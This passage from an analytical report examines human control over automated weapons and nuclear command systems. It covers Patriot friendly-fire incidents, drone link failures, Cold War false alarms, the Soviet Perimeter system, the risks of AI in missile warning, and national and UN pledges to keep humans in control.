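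After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. This restored human approval, but Hawley points out that there is often no time to get it before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the new rule went untested in the war. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended manual operation and safe areas for friendly aircraft. The British decided to have aircraft check their identification signal with controllers after take-off, and to fit the Tornado with a cockpit warning of any failure.

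The Army later revised Patriot's software, increased oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question how the system had classified an object. But by 2017, Hawley found that training was not much longer than before and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and that when it fails they take longer to understand the situation than if they had been operating the machine themselves. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

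Removing the automation would not end such accidents. On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews.

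### When the link fails

A supervisor who reacts in time can still fail if the order to stop never reaches the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can break the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so both armies have a strong reason to jam them.

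ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes Ukrainian drone crews using fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, which work until somebody cuts them, as well as last-mile guidance. CSIS says that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. It is less consistent about full autonomy, saying both that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. There is much stronger evidence that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy than there is about how far they have gone.

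People decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses its link to the operator. They can program it to give up, to continue towards a target the operator has already selected, or to look for a target itself. If it gives up, no attack takes place unless the operator can still veto it, but an enemy can stop the drone by jamming the link.

If a drone loses its link two kilometres from the target and continues at 100 kilometres an hour, its operator cannot recall it during the 72 seconds it takes to get there. A bus at 50 kilometres an hour can travel a kilometre in that time. If the drone looks for its own target, the human is out of the loop from the moment the link fails, even if the army calls the drone operator-supervised.

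### One supervisor, many drones

Ukrainian and Russian forces typically need three to six people for a strike with one small drone, according to CSIS. The team includes a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies would like one person to control several drones instead. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of teams of drones under "a single human operator". If one person controlled 20 drones, each drone would get an eightieth of the human attention it would get from a team of four.

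Suppose the operator looks at each of the 20 drones in turn for three seconds, so a full round takes a minute. If a drone needs 15 seconds from choosing a target to hitting it, the operator has only about a one-in-four chance of turning to it in that time, and then has three seconds to spot a mistake.

Alerts would help, since the software could call the operator only when a drone had chosen a target. But drones that fly together tend to arrive at about the same time, so their alerts would too. Checking 20 alerts at 8 seconds each would take 160 seconds, and the operator would have time to check only one or two before the drones struck. A button that recalls the whole swarm would be much faster, but it would be harder to decide to use, because the operator might have to abandon 19 good attacks to prevent one bad one.

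Supervision may also stop just when it is needed. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) imagines a future unit that protects itself with a swarm of small drones. The drones ram enemy aircraft while an operator supervises them on a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander could release the operator to join the fight and let the swarm continue alone. That makes sense for a unit fighting to survive, but nobody would then be watching to stop the drones from ramming a friendly helicopter coming to help.

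### Are limits set before launch enough?

Deveraux thinks that people worry too much about the final moments of a strike, because humans always control autonomous weapons by designing them, giving them missions and deciding when and where to use them. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, considers human judgment sufficient if the weapon's use follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Horowitz makes a similar point with a future missile that finds its own target where no radio works. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has chosen to fire. Armies have always accepted the same limit with artillery shells, which a gunner can't recall after firing.

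The loss of the Tornado supports part of this argument. People had set the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile long before that night, and tighter criteria might have saved the aircraft even if no one on the ground had reacted faster.

But the claim that humans are always in control is too broad, because it also covers landmines, which people design and place. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that no weapon would be outside human control, so telling a commander that a weapon was under human control would convey nothing. Deveraux's practical proposals are more useful. Planners would set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. They could also restrict the weapon to targets that are hard to confuse with civilian ones, such as tracked vehicles.

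The main objection is that planners can't foresee how a scene will change, as with the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. This problem grows the longer the weapon searches, even if the commander's decision at the start was just as careful. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a target enters the area every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters is under 1 per cent in the first minute, about 15 per cent in 20 minutes and 99 per cent in nine hours.

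The Air Force and Army developed a small munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, that would search an area for vehicles and attack them. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions.

A weapon that waits a long time for a target can be safer if it attacks only a narrow type of target. The Navy's CAPTOR mine, a Cold War weapon, lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. It did not attack surface ships, which limited the risk to civilians because they are rarely aboard submarines. It could still have attacked after a ceasefire, because it had no way to detect one.

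Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Army Technology that a person who can only veto a target the machine has chosen lacks meaningful control, because control requires deliberation. Deveraux also gives little weight to a last-second veto. They disagree about whether deliberating about a type of target before launch can replace deliberating about the specific target the weapon finds.

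A commander's decision to activate a weapon can be enough human control when the area is small, the time is short and the targets are distinctive. The Phalanx gun meets those conditions when it defends a ship in open water during a missile attack. A drone that spends hours searching a public road for trucks does not, so its commander needs either a working veto or a time limit short enough to force a new decision before much has changed. Jamming can block the veto, but the drone can still turn back after a set time, such as twenty minutes, without a radio link.

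## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI could enter it

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that warn the president of an attack and carry an order to the forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the number of components at more than 250. The armed forces added them piece by piece over decades.

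The system must meet two conflicting requirements, which experts call the "always/never" rule. Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order, even after an attack has wrecked much of the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. Anything that makes a launch faster or more certain helps meet the first requirement but may make the second harder to guarantee.

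### From a warning to a launch

Suppose Russia fires a hundred silo-based missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of their engines within minutes of liftoff. Once the missiles have climbed high enough, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain track them too. Software processes both streams of data, and crews judge whether the signals show a real attack. Early warning is supposed to come from several independent sources, so that a fault in one isn't mistaken for an attack. Satellite data alone might still be enough to wake the president, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how the Pentagon is modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

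Officers set up a series of conference calls, first to assess the warning. If the warning seems credible, the president joins a call with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces. The STRATCOM commander explains the options for retaliation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

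A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans, codes and communications equipment. The president picks an option and proves their identity with codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". Nobody else has to agree. General John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, said his job was to advise and the president had the authority to order a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, adds that nobody can countermand the order if the alarm that prompted it turns out to be false.

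Staff at the Pentagon's command centre then turn the decision into a short coded message and send it over several radio and satellite channels at once. Very low frequency radio reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and at least two people must confirm it and act together. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only with the right code.

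People are in the loop throughout by the do-nothing test, because no missile leaves its silo if the warning crews, the president or the launch crews do nothing. The warning crews judge whether an attack is under way, the president judges whether to retaliate, and the launch crews check only that the order is genuine. A launch crew that follows its procedures will therefore carry out a genuine order even if it was based on a false alarm.

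### The minutes available

A missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, or 15 from a submarine closer to the coast, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that a president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles. The exact timing of each step would vary from case to case, but a rough budget that fits Blair's estimate might look like this:

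| Step | Who must act | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody, because satellites and their software report the launch | 2 |
| Assessment | Warning crews judge whether the signals are real | 3 |
| Conference | Senior officers brief the president | 3 |
| Decision | The president chooses an option and proves their identity | 10 |
| Order | Staff write the coded message and send it | 2 |
| Launch | Crews check the codes and launch together | 3 |

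These steps take 23 minutes, which leaves seven in reserve. If the missiles come from a submarine 15 minutes away, the steps other than the president's decision take 13 minutes, leaving the president two minutes to decide and no reserve. A study by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, describes an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time.

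Much of the time pressure comes from wanting to keep the option of firing the land-based missiles before an attack could destroy them in their silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could retaliate much later. Bombers can take off on a warning and, unlike missiles, turn back if it proves false.

Strategists have argued about launching on warning since the Cold War. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, condemned it (National Security Archive, 2019). The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions or only once the attack was over, but it keeps the missiles ready. Before becoming head of STRATCOM, Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll opposed lowering their alert level, arguing that ready missiles complicate any enemy's plan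 to attack (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*).

### Targets prepared in advance

Planners prepare nuclear strike options and match weapons to targets beforehand, and the president chooses among those options during those ten minutes. Preparing the options in advance leaves time for careful checking, which the reviewers of fast-moving conventional campaigns often lack. But the president has to depend on other people's judgments about places that most presidents will never have heard of. Prepared plans can also go out of date, as the records on the school in Minab apparently did.

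STRATCOM can also adapt plans during a crisis, for example to offer the president a smaller strike than any in the library. Adaptive targeting means updating the targets and their priorities as new intelligence arrives. Suppose a prepared plan aims a warhead at a garrison for mobile missile launchers, and the launchers move into a forest. Analysts look for them, change the aim point if they find them, and check whether another weapon would now work better.

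Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to speed up targeting by re-ranking targets as the data change, which would leave officers less time to check each change. AI could also be dangerous even if the software works well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that a country may build more weapons if it fears that AI can find the ones it relies on for retaliation. In a crisis, the same fear could tempt its leaders to fire first.

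### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack, showed a massive Soviet missile strike because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters launched, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected anything, and within minutes concluded that the alarm was false. Officials had already held a threat assessment conference, but Hays notes that it never escalated to a missile attack conference.

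On June 3, 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose sensors showed no attack. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. The equipment regularly sent messages with zeros in the field for the number of missiles, and the failing chip was replacing zeros with twos.

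In the best-known case, shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the warning centre near Moscow that night. He knew the system was new and flawed. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because firing five would invite retaliation and leave most Soviet forces intact. Ground radars showed no missiles, but that proved little at first, since missiles launched a few minutes earlier would not yet have risen into view.

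Petrov reported a malfunction and then waited to see whether anything landed. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had endorsed it, so the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war can't be proven. He did keep a false report of an attack from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to judge it.

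Modern software would have helped most with the 1980 alarm, when a program that compared the displays with the raw sensor data could have detected the mismatch at once. In 1983, software trained on plenty of reflections might have recognised one, but the Soviet satellites were so new that engineers would have had few examples. The 1979 alarm is the most troubling case for AI, because the exercise data were meant to look like a Soviet attack, and a program that was good at recognising attacks would probably have classified them as real. A separate check of the sensors exposed the error.

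People caught all three errors, but that is also weak evidence that they catch such errors reliably. Even if they caught only 37 per cent of them, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching three in a row. None of the other alarms led to a launch either, which is somewhat reassuring. But crews today work with different equipment, and a good record in the 1980s doesn't show how they would behave if an AI system classified an alarm with high confidence as a real attack.

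### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet planners worried that an American strike could kill their leaders before those leaders could order a launch, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It went on duty in 1985. Its core is a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to surviving forces as they fly over the country. Cortino and Murphy describe a similar American system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the United States developed in 1961 to broadcast launch codes from a missile if leaders had no other way to send them.

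Perimeter does more before its command rockets take off. Outsiders know about these steps mainly from Soviet veterans such as Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. By their account, leaders have to activate Perimeter in a crisis. It then uses sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shaking ground, flashes and radiation, and checks whether its links to the military leadership still work. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker, who decide whether to fire the command rockets. If they do, the remaining missiles can launch largely automatically.

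If the veterans are right, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop. Designers considered a fully automatic version, but the veterans say it was never adopted. However, the officers in the bunker would have lost contact with all their superiors and would have little information beyond the sensor readings. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. The public does not know how much of the current version runs automatically.

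A good argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure retaliation will follow can wait when a warning comes in, and many false alarms would become evident within half an hour. But a mistaken activation, a broken communications link and a false sign of explosions could together leave the decision to people who can't check any of it.

### Where automation works and where AI might follow

Automation has been part of nuclear warning from the start. In the 1950s the American SAGE network used large computers to process radar data and guide fighters towards Soviet bombers. By the 1970s, satellites could automatically pick out a missile's plume from the background. The Federation of American Scientists says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, though people still interpret the results.

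Most new proposals for missile warning aim to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect readings that suggest a sensor fault. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

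For the leaders' conference, Hays describes tools that would simulate, during the crisis, how an enemy might react to each option. Planners could use AI to adapt strike options and, after an attack, to estimate which forces had survived. AI could also detect jamming or a cyberattack on communications and reroute messages faster than people could. The least controversial proposal is maintenance software that would predict which antenna or generator was about to fail.

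Hays ranks such uses by risk. Maintenance and training simulators are low risk. Automatic rerouting of messages is medium risk, because the software might accidentally cut a key official out of the discussion. Assessing threats with a model that nobody can explain is high risk if its output drives a decision to launch on warning. That ranking is sensible, since an AI that wrongly predicts a generator failure wastes only a few hours of a technician's time. But the risk depends on how people use the output, and a summary that starts as background reading may become the main thing a president sees.

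STRATCOM's leaders have mostly said they want AI to help people handle information. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command before Correll, told senators in 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and promised that people would keep the final say. According to Saltini and colleagues, Cotton called AI central to modernising NC3 and wanted to use it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions. He also asked for research into how AI could cause failures that spread through the system.

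Correll told a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it replaced its nuclear forces and modernised NC3, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* adds that Correll wanted the military to protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions. His concern fits the history of false alarms, since bad information caused all three.

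Accounts of how far this has gone differ. Saltini and colleagues thought in 2025 that cutting-edge AI was very likely already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. That is weak evidence about launch decisions, because the laboratories mainly look after warheads and some of the work was testing the models for dangers. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although AI was entering NC3 cybersecurity.

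AI could still influence nuclear decisions without anyone intending it to. Many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, a problem experts call entanglement. If the Pentagon bought an AI program to track conventional missiles in the Middle East, and its output appeared on a display that nuclear warning crews also use, the program would influence nuclear warning even if no official had approved it for that purpose. Hays points out that the Pentagon is deploying new networks of small satellites faster than it can work out how to certify them for nuclear use.

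### How much one alarm proves

A short calculation with invented figures shows why independent sensors matter. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, although the true chance is unknown. Suppose also that a sensor would detect 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, you would expect one attack and 1,000 false alarms. So when the sensor gives an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about one in 1,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

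(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Now add a second sensor that is just as good and fails for unrelated reasons. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, because 0.001 × 0.001 is 0.000001. Both would detect a real attack about 98 per cent of the time. If they agree, the calculation becomes:

(0.98 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.000001) ≈ 50 per cent

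The second alarm has raised the chance of a real attack from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is still a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. A third independent sensor that agreed would raise the chance to about 99.9 per cent.

All of this depends on the sensors failing separately. Satellites and radars usually do, because they detect missiles in different ways. Sunlight reflected off a cloud, for example, can cause a false alarm in an infrared camera but not in a radar. If one AI model processes both feeds, a bad software update or a hacker could affect both at once. The model might also interpret faint radar noise as missiles because the satellites have just reported a launch. If every false alarm from one feed produces a false alarm from the other, two alarms are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance of a real attack falls back to about 0.1 per cent.

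Even a small overlap in false alarms makes agreement between the feeds much weaker evidence of an attack. If the second feed repeats just one in 100 of the first feed's false alarms, a double alarm means about a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 50 per cent. An AI upgrade could therefore make each feed more accurate but the combined warning less reliable. Suppose the model cuts each feed's false alarms by a factor of ten, to one day in 10,000, but one in ten of those now affects both feeds. False double alarms become ten times as common as when the original feeds failed independently, and a double alarm again means only about a 9 per cent chance of attack. If engineers made the same improvement using separate software for each feed, and the two programs failed independently, a double alarm would mean a 99 per cent chance.

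How seriously to take an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack that day was one in 100, a single alarm would mean about a 91 per cent chance that an attack was under way. Leaders are right to consider the political situation, as Petrov did. But if an AI system also wrote the intelligence assessments they relied on, the same error could make them expect an attack and then seem to confirm it.

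### More time or false confidence

Supporters of AI in warning systems have a strong case. In the timeline above, software that saved a minute of assessment and a minute of briefing would give the president 12 minutes instead of 10. In a submarine attack, the same savings would double that time from two minutes to four. Hays adds that clearer data could allow longer discussions among more people. If the software also removed false alarms before they reached a conference, leaders would face fewer such decisions.

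AI can save only so much time. It cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, so leaders would still have to wait for independent confirmation. They also might not use the extra minutes to think, because the armed forces could treat a faster assessment as a reason to expect a faster decision, especially if they believed a rival was speeding up too. Hays therefore recommends putting resilience ahead of speed. A president willing to wait for the first explosions would gain far more time than any software could provide, but would risk losing the land-based missiles.

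The opposing worry is that AI would make people more confident in their judgments but no more accurate. Agahi notes that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A hallucination in a confident written summary might also be harder to notice than a false blip on a radar screen.

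Automation bias could also worsen as the software improved, because if AI made serious false alarms so rare that most officers never saw one, few crews would have practice questioning its warnings. Exercises with simulated attacks could keep them alert, but the 1979 false alarm began when exercise data got into the live system, so commanders would have to run the exercises on separate equipment.

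The two sides disagree less if AI is used mainly to find reasons why an alarm might be false. A program that detects a broken chip or a reflection gives a crew something specific to check. If the program wrongly dismisses a real attack, the United States may lose its land-based missiles but could still retaliate from submarines, whereas wrongly confirming a false alarm could help start a nuclear war. Those who consider the land-based missiles essential would reply that an enemy might learn to fool the program and then attack. That danger is a reason to let the program display evidence that an alarm may be false, but not remove the alarm.

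### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic checks of whether nuclear weapons and the systems around them are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold reviews that account for AI. It argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough when AI shapes the intelligence, warnings and options that reach that person. Earlier reviewers could also assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe with a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

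The Federation of American Scientists' memo makes a more specific proposal, that the Pentagon and the agency in charge of nuclear warheads agree on a standard way to assess AI before they put it into nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model invents things in realistic conditions, attack it as an enemy might, and watch how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test is the most valuable, because a model can pass every technical check and still mislead an exhausted crew.

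The memo would have STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office carry out the assessments. Both have the necessary knowledge and access, but STRATCOM also wants the technology, so it would in part be judging its own purchases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative insists on independent assessments, which would avoid that conflict of interest, but few people outside government both understand nuclear operations and have permission to see how they work.

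Reviewers could trace every warning that reaches the president back to its sensors and mark each point where two supposedly independent feeds pass through the same software. They could then simulate a fault in one feed, on a copy of the system, and see whether the other feed's result changes. If it does, crews can no longer count the two feeds as separate evidence. Engineers may update an AI model many times between periodic reviews, so they would need to repeat this test after every update.

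## Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but has none from Israel or North Korea. Some of the promises cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information used to make it.

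### What the United States has promised

The broad wording dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the paper doesn't mention AI. That may be an advantage, because the promise then applies to any kind of automation.

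Two months later, the Biden administration promised in its statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is a little stricter than the joint paper, because a human in the loop has to approve something before it goes ahead, while "involvement" could describe an officer who only watches a system work.

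The best-known promise came on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no agreement, and each government published its own account of the meeting. Neither account extends the promise to informing the decision or carrying it out.

In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This covers only what happens after the president decides, but it is unusually concrete, because someone has to act, such as by turning a key, before a weapon is launched. "Should" is weak wording for a law, and the fact sheet mentions no penalty, but a president can't cancel a statute with a memorandum.

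American diplomats have not always pressed for the broad wording. In 2023, the State Department invited other countries to join its declaration on military AI. The original draft contained the "informing and executing" language, but according to Shanahan, the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### The memorandum that Trump cancelled

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on the use of AI by national security agencies. The White House issued it with the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework regulated three groups of AI uses: those that are prohibited, those that are high-impact, and those that affect federal personnel (Arms Control Association, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*).

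One of the prohibitions barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* summarised this as a ban on any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, which makes the rule sound narrower than it was. For example, software that sent its own assessment of an attack to the president without going through an officer could have broken the rule, even though it would not have deployed a weapon.

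The framework turned an international promise into an instruction to officials. If a programme manager wanted to buy such software, a government lawyer could cite the prohibition and refuse. A sentence in a working paper for a treaty conference would be a much weaker basis for refusing.

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, which officials wrote to fulfil a section of NSM-25. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". It does not specifically object to the nuclear prohibition.

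The new memorandum ordered two documents that could restore the prohibition: a policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Both were due by September 3. The government does not appear to have published a replacement for the nuclear clause, though it may have written one without releasing it.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the two presidents' memorandums. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), he notes that both hold commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. The comparison is fair in general, but the old rules contained an explicit prohibition concerning nuclear weapons that the new public rules lack.

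### Which American promises still stand

In May 2026, a month before the cancellation, the Trump administration told NPT members that it would keep a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use. This broad promise is the most recent public American commitment, and NSPM-11 doesn't withdraw it.

The wording has changed slightly since 2022. The Biden administration promised a human in the loop for *all actions critical to* informing the president, while the Trump administration promised one for informing the president. The new promise could be broader, because officials can no longer exclude a step by saying it isn't critical. It could also be weaker, because a single officer who reads out the final briefing might satisfy it. The change may only have been meant to shorten the sentence.

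No new Nuclear Posture Review has replaced the 2022 document, but the officials in charge prefer the one from 2018. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that there were no plans for a new review and praised the policy of Trump's first term, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon is also planning to revise its guidance on nuclear employment and give tactical weapons a larger role.

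| Promise | What people must control | Form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Informing and executing decisions | Paper for a treaty conference | France cited it again in 2026 |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and executing decisions to start or stop | Executive policy | No successor, but officials prefer the 2018 review |
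| NSM-25 framework, October 2024 | Informing and executing decisions to start or stop | Rule for agencies | Cancelled in June 2026 |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use | Leaders' statement | No known withdrawal |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Executing decisions | Statute | In force |
| US report to NPT members, May 2026 | Informing and executing decisions to start or stop | Statement to other governments | Latest US promise |

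Only one of these promises has the force of law, and it does not cover what the president sees before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI launch decisions would not cover that either.

### Russia and China

Russia accepts human control as a principle but resists other countries' definitions of it. In its 2026 report to NPT members, it said that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by the country's top political and military leaders. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes a further line calling this approach an "immutable constant". But in comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them.

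The Russian wording is loose enough to cover Perimeter, the Soviet-built system that can pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. If those officers must act before the missiles launch, human judgment plays a decisive role, even if they know very little.

China changed its position within six months. In May 2024, at talks in Geneva, Chinese officials rejected limits on AI in nuclear forces, and according to The Washington Times (2024) they said even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence. In September, an international summit on military AI in Seoul produced a document that used the "informing and executing" language, and China declined to endorse it. Xi accepted the narrower sentence in November. A year later, China said in a white paper that people must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control".

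China has therefore accepted that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not publicly that they must also control the information behind it. Scharre and Depp had argued for this kind of agreement in a 2024 article on the opportunities and risks of bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command. In June 2026, they called China's statement a valuable first step and the overall progress modest. That seems right, given that Beijing had refused to discuss the matter half a year before Xi agreed to it.

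### The vote at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that these systems would not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding.

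The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, says that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

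Britain and France thus voted against a text that quoted their own promise with approval. Neither country opposed or abstained on a more general resolution on military AI that the Assembly passed the same day, so they probably objected to something specific to the nuclear text. They may have objected to its scope. The 2022 joint paper covers actions critical to a decision, while the resolution covers whole command systems, which, read literally, include a radio network that reroutes messages automatically. The resolution also describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement nuclear-armed states are usually reluctant to endorse.

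The United States objected to both resolutions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the U.S. explanation that the general resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. This is an objection to international oversight and doesn't show that the United States wants to automate a nuclear launch.

At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

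### One crisis under two wordings

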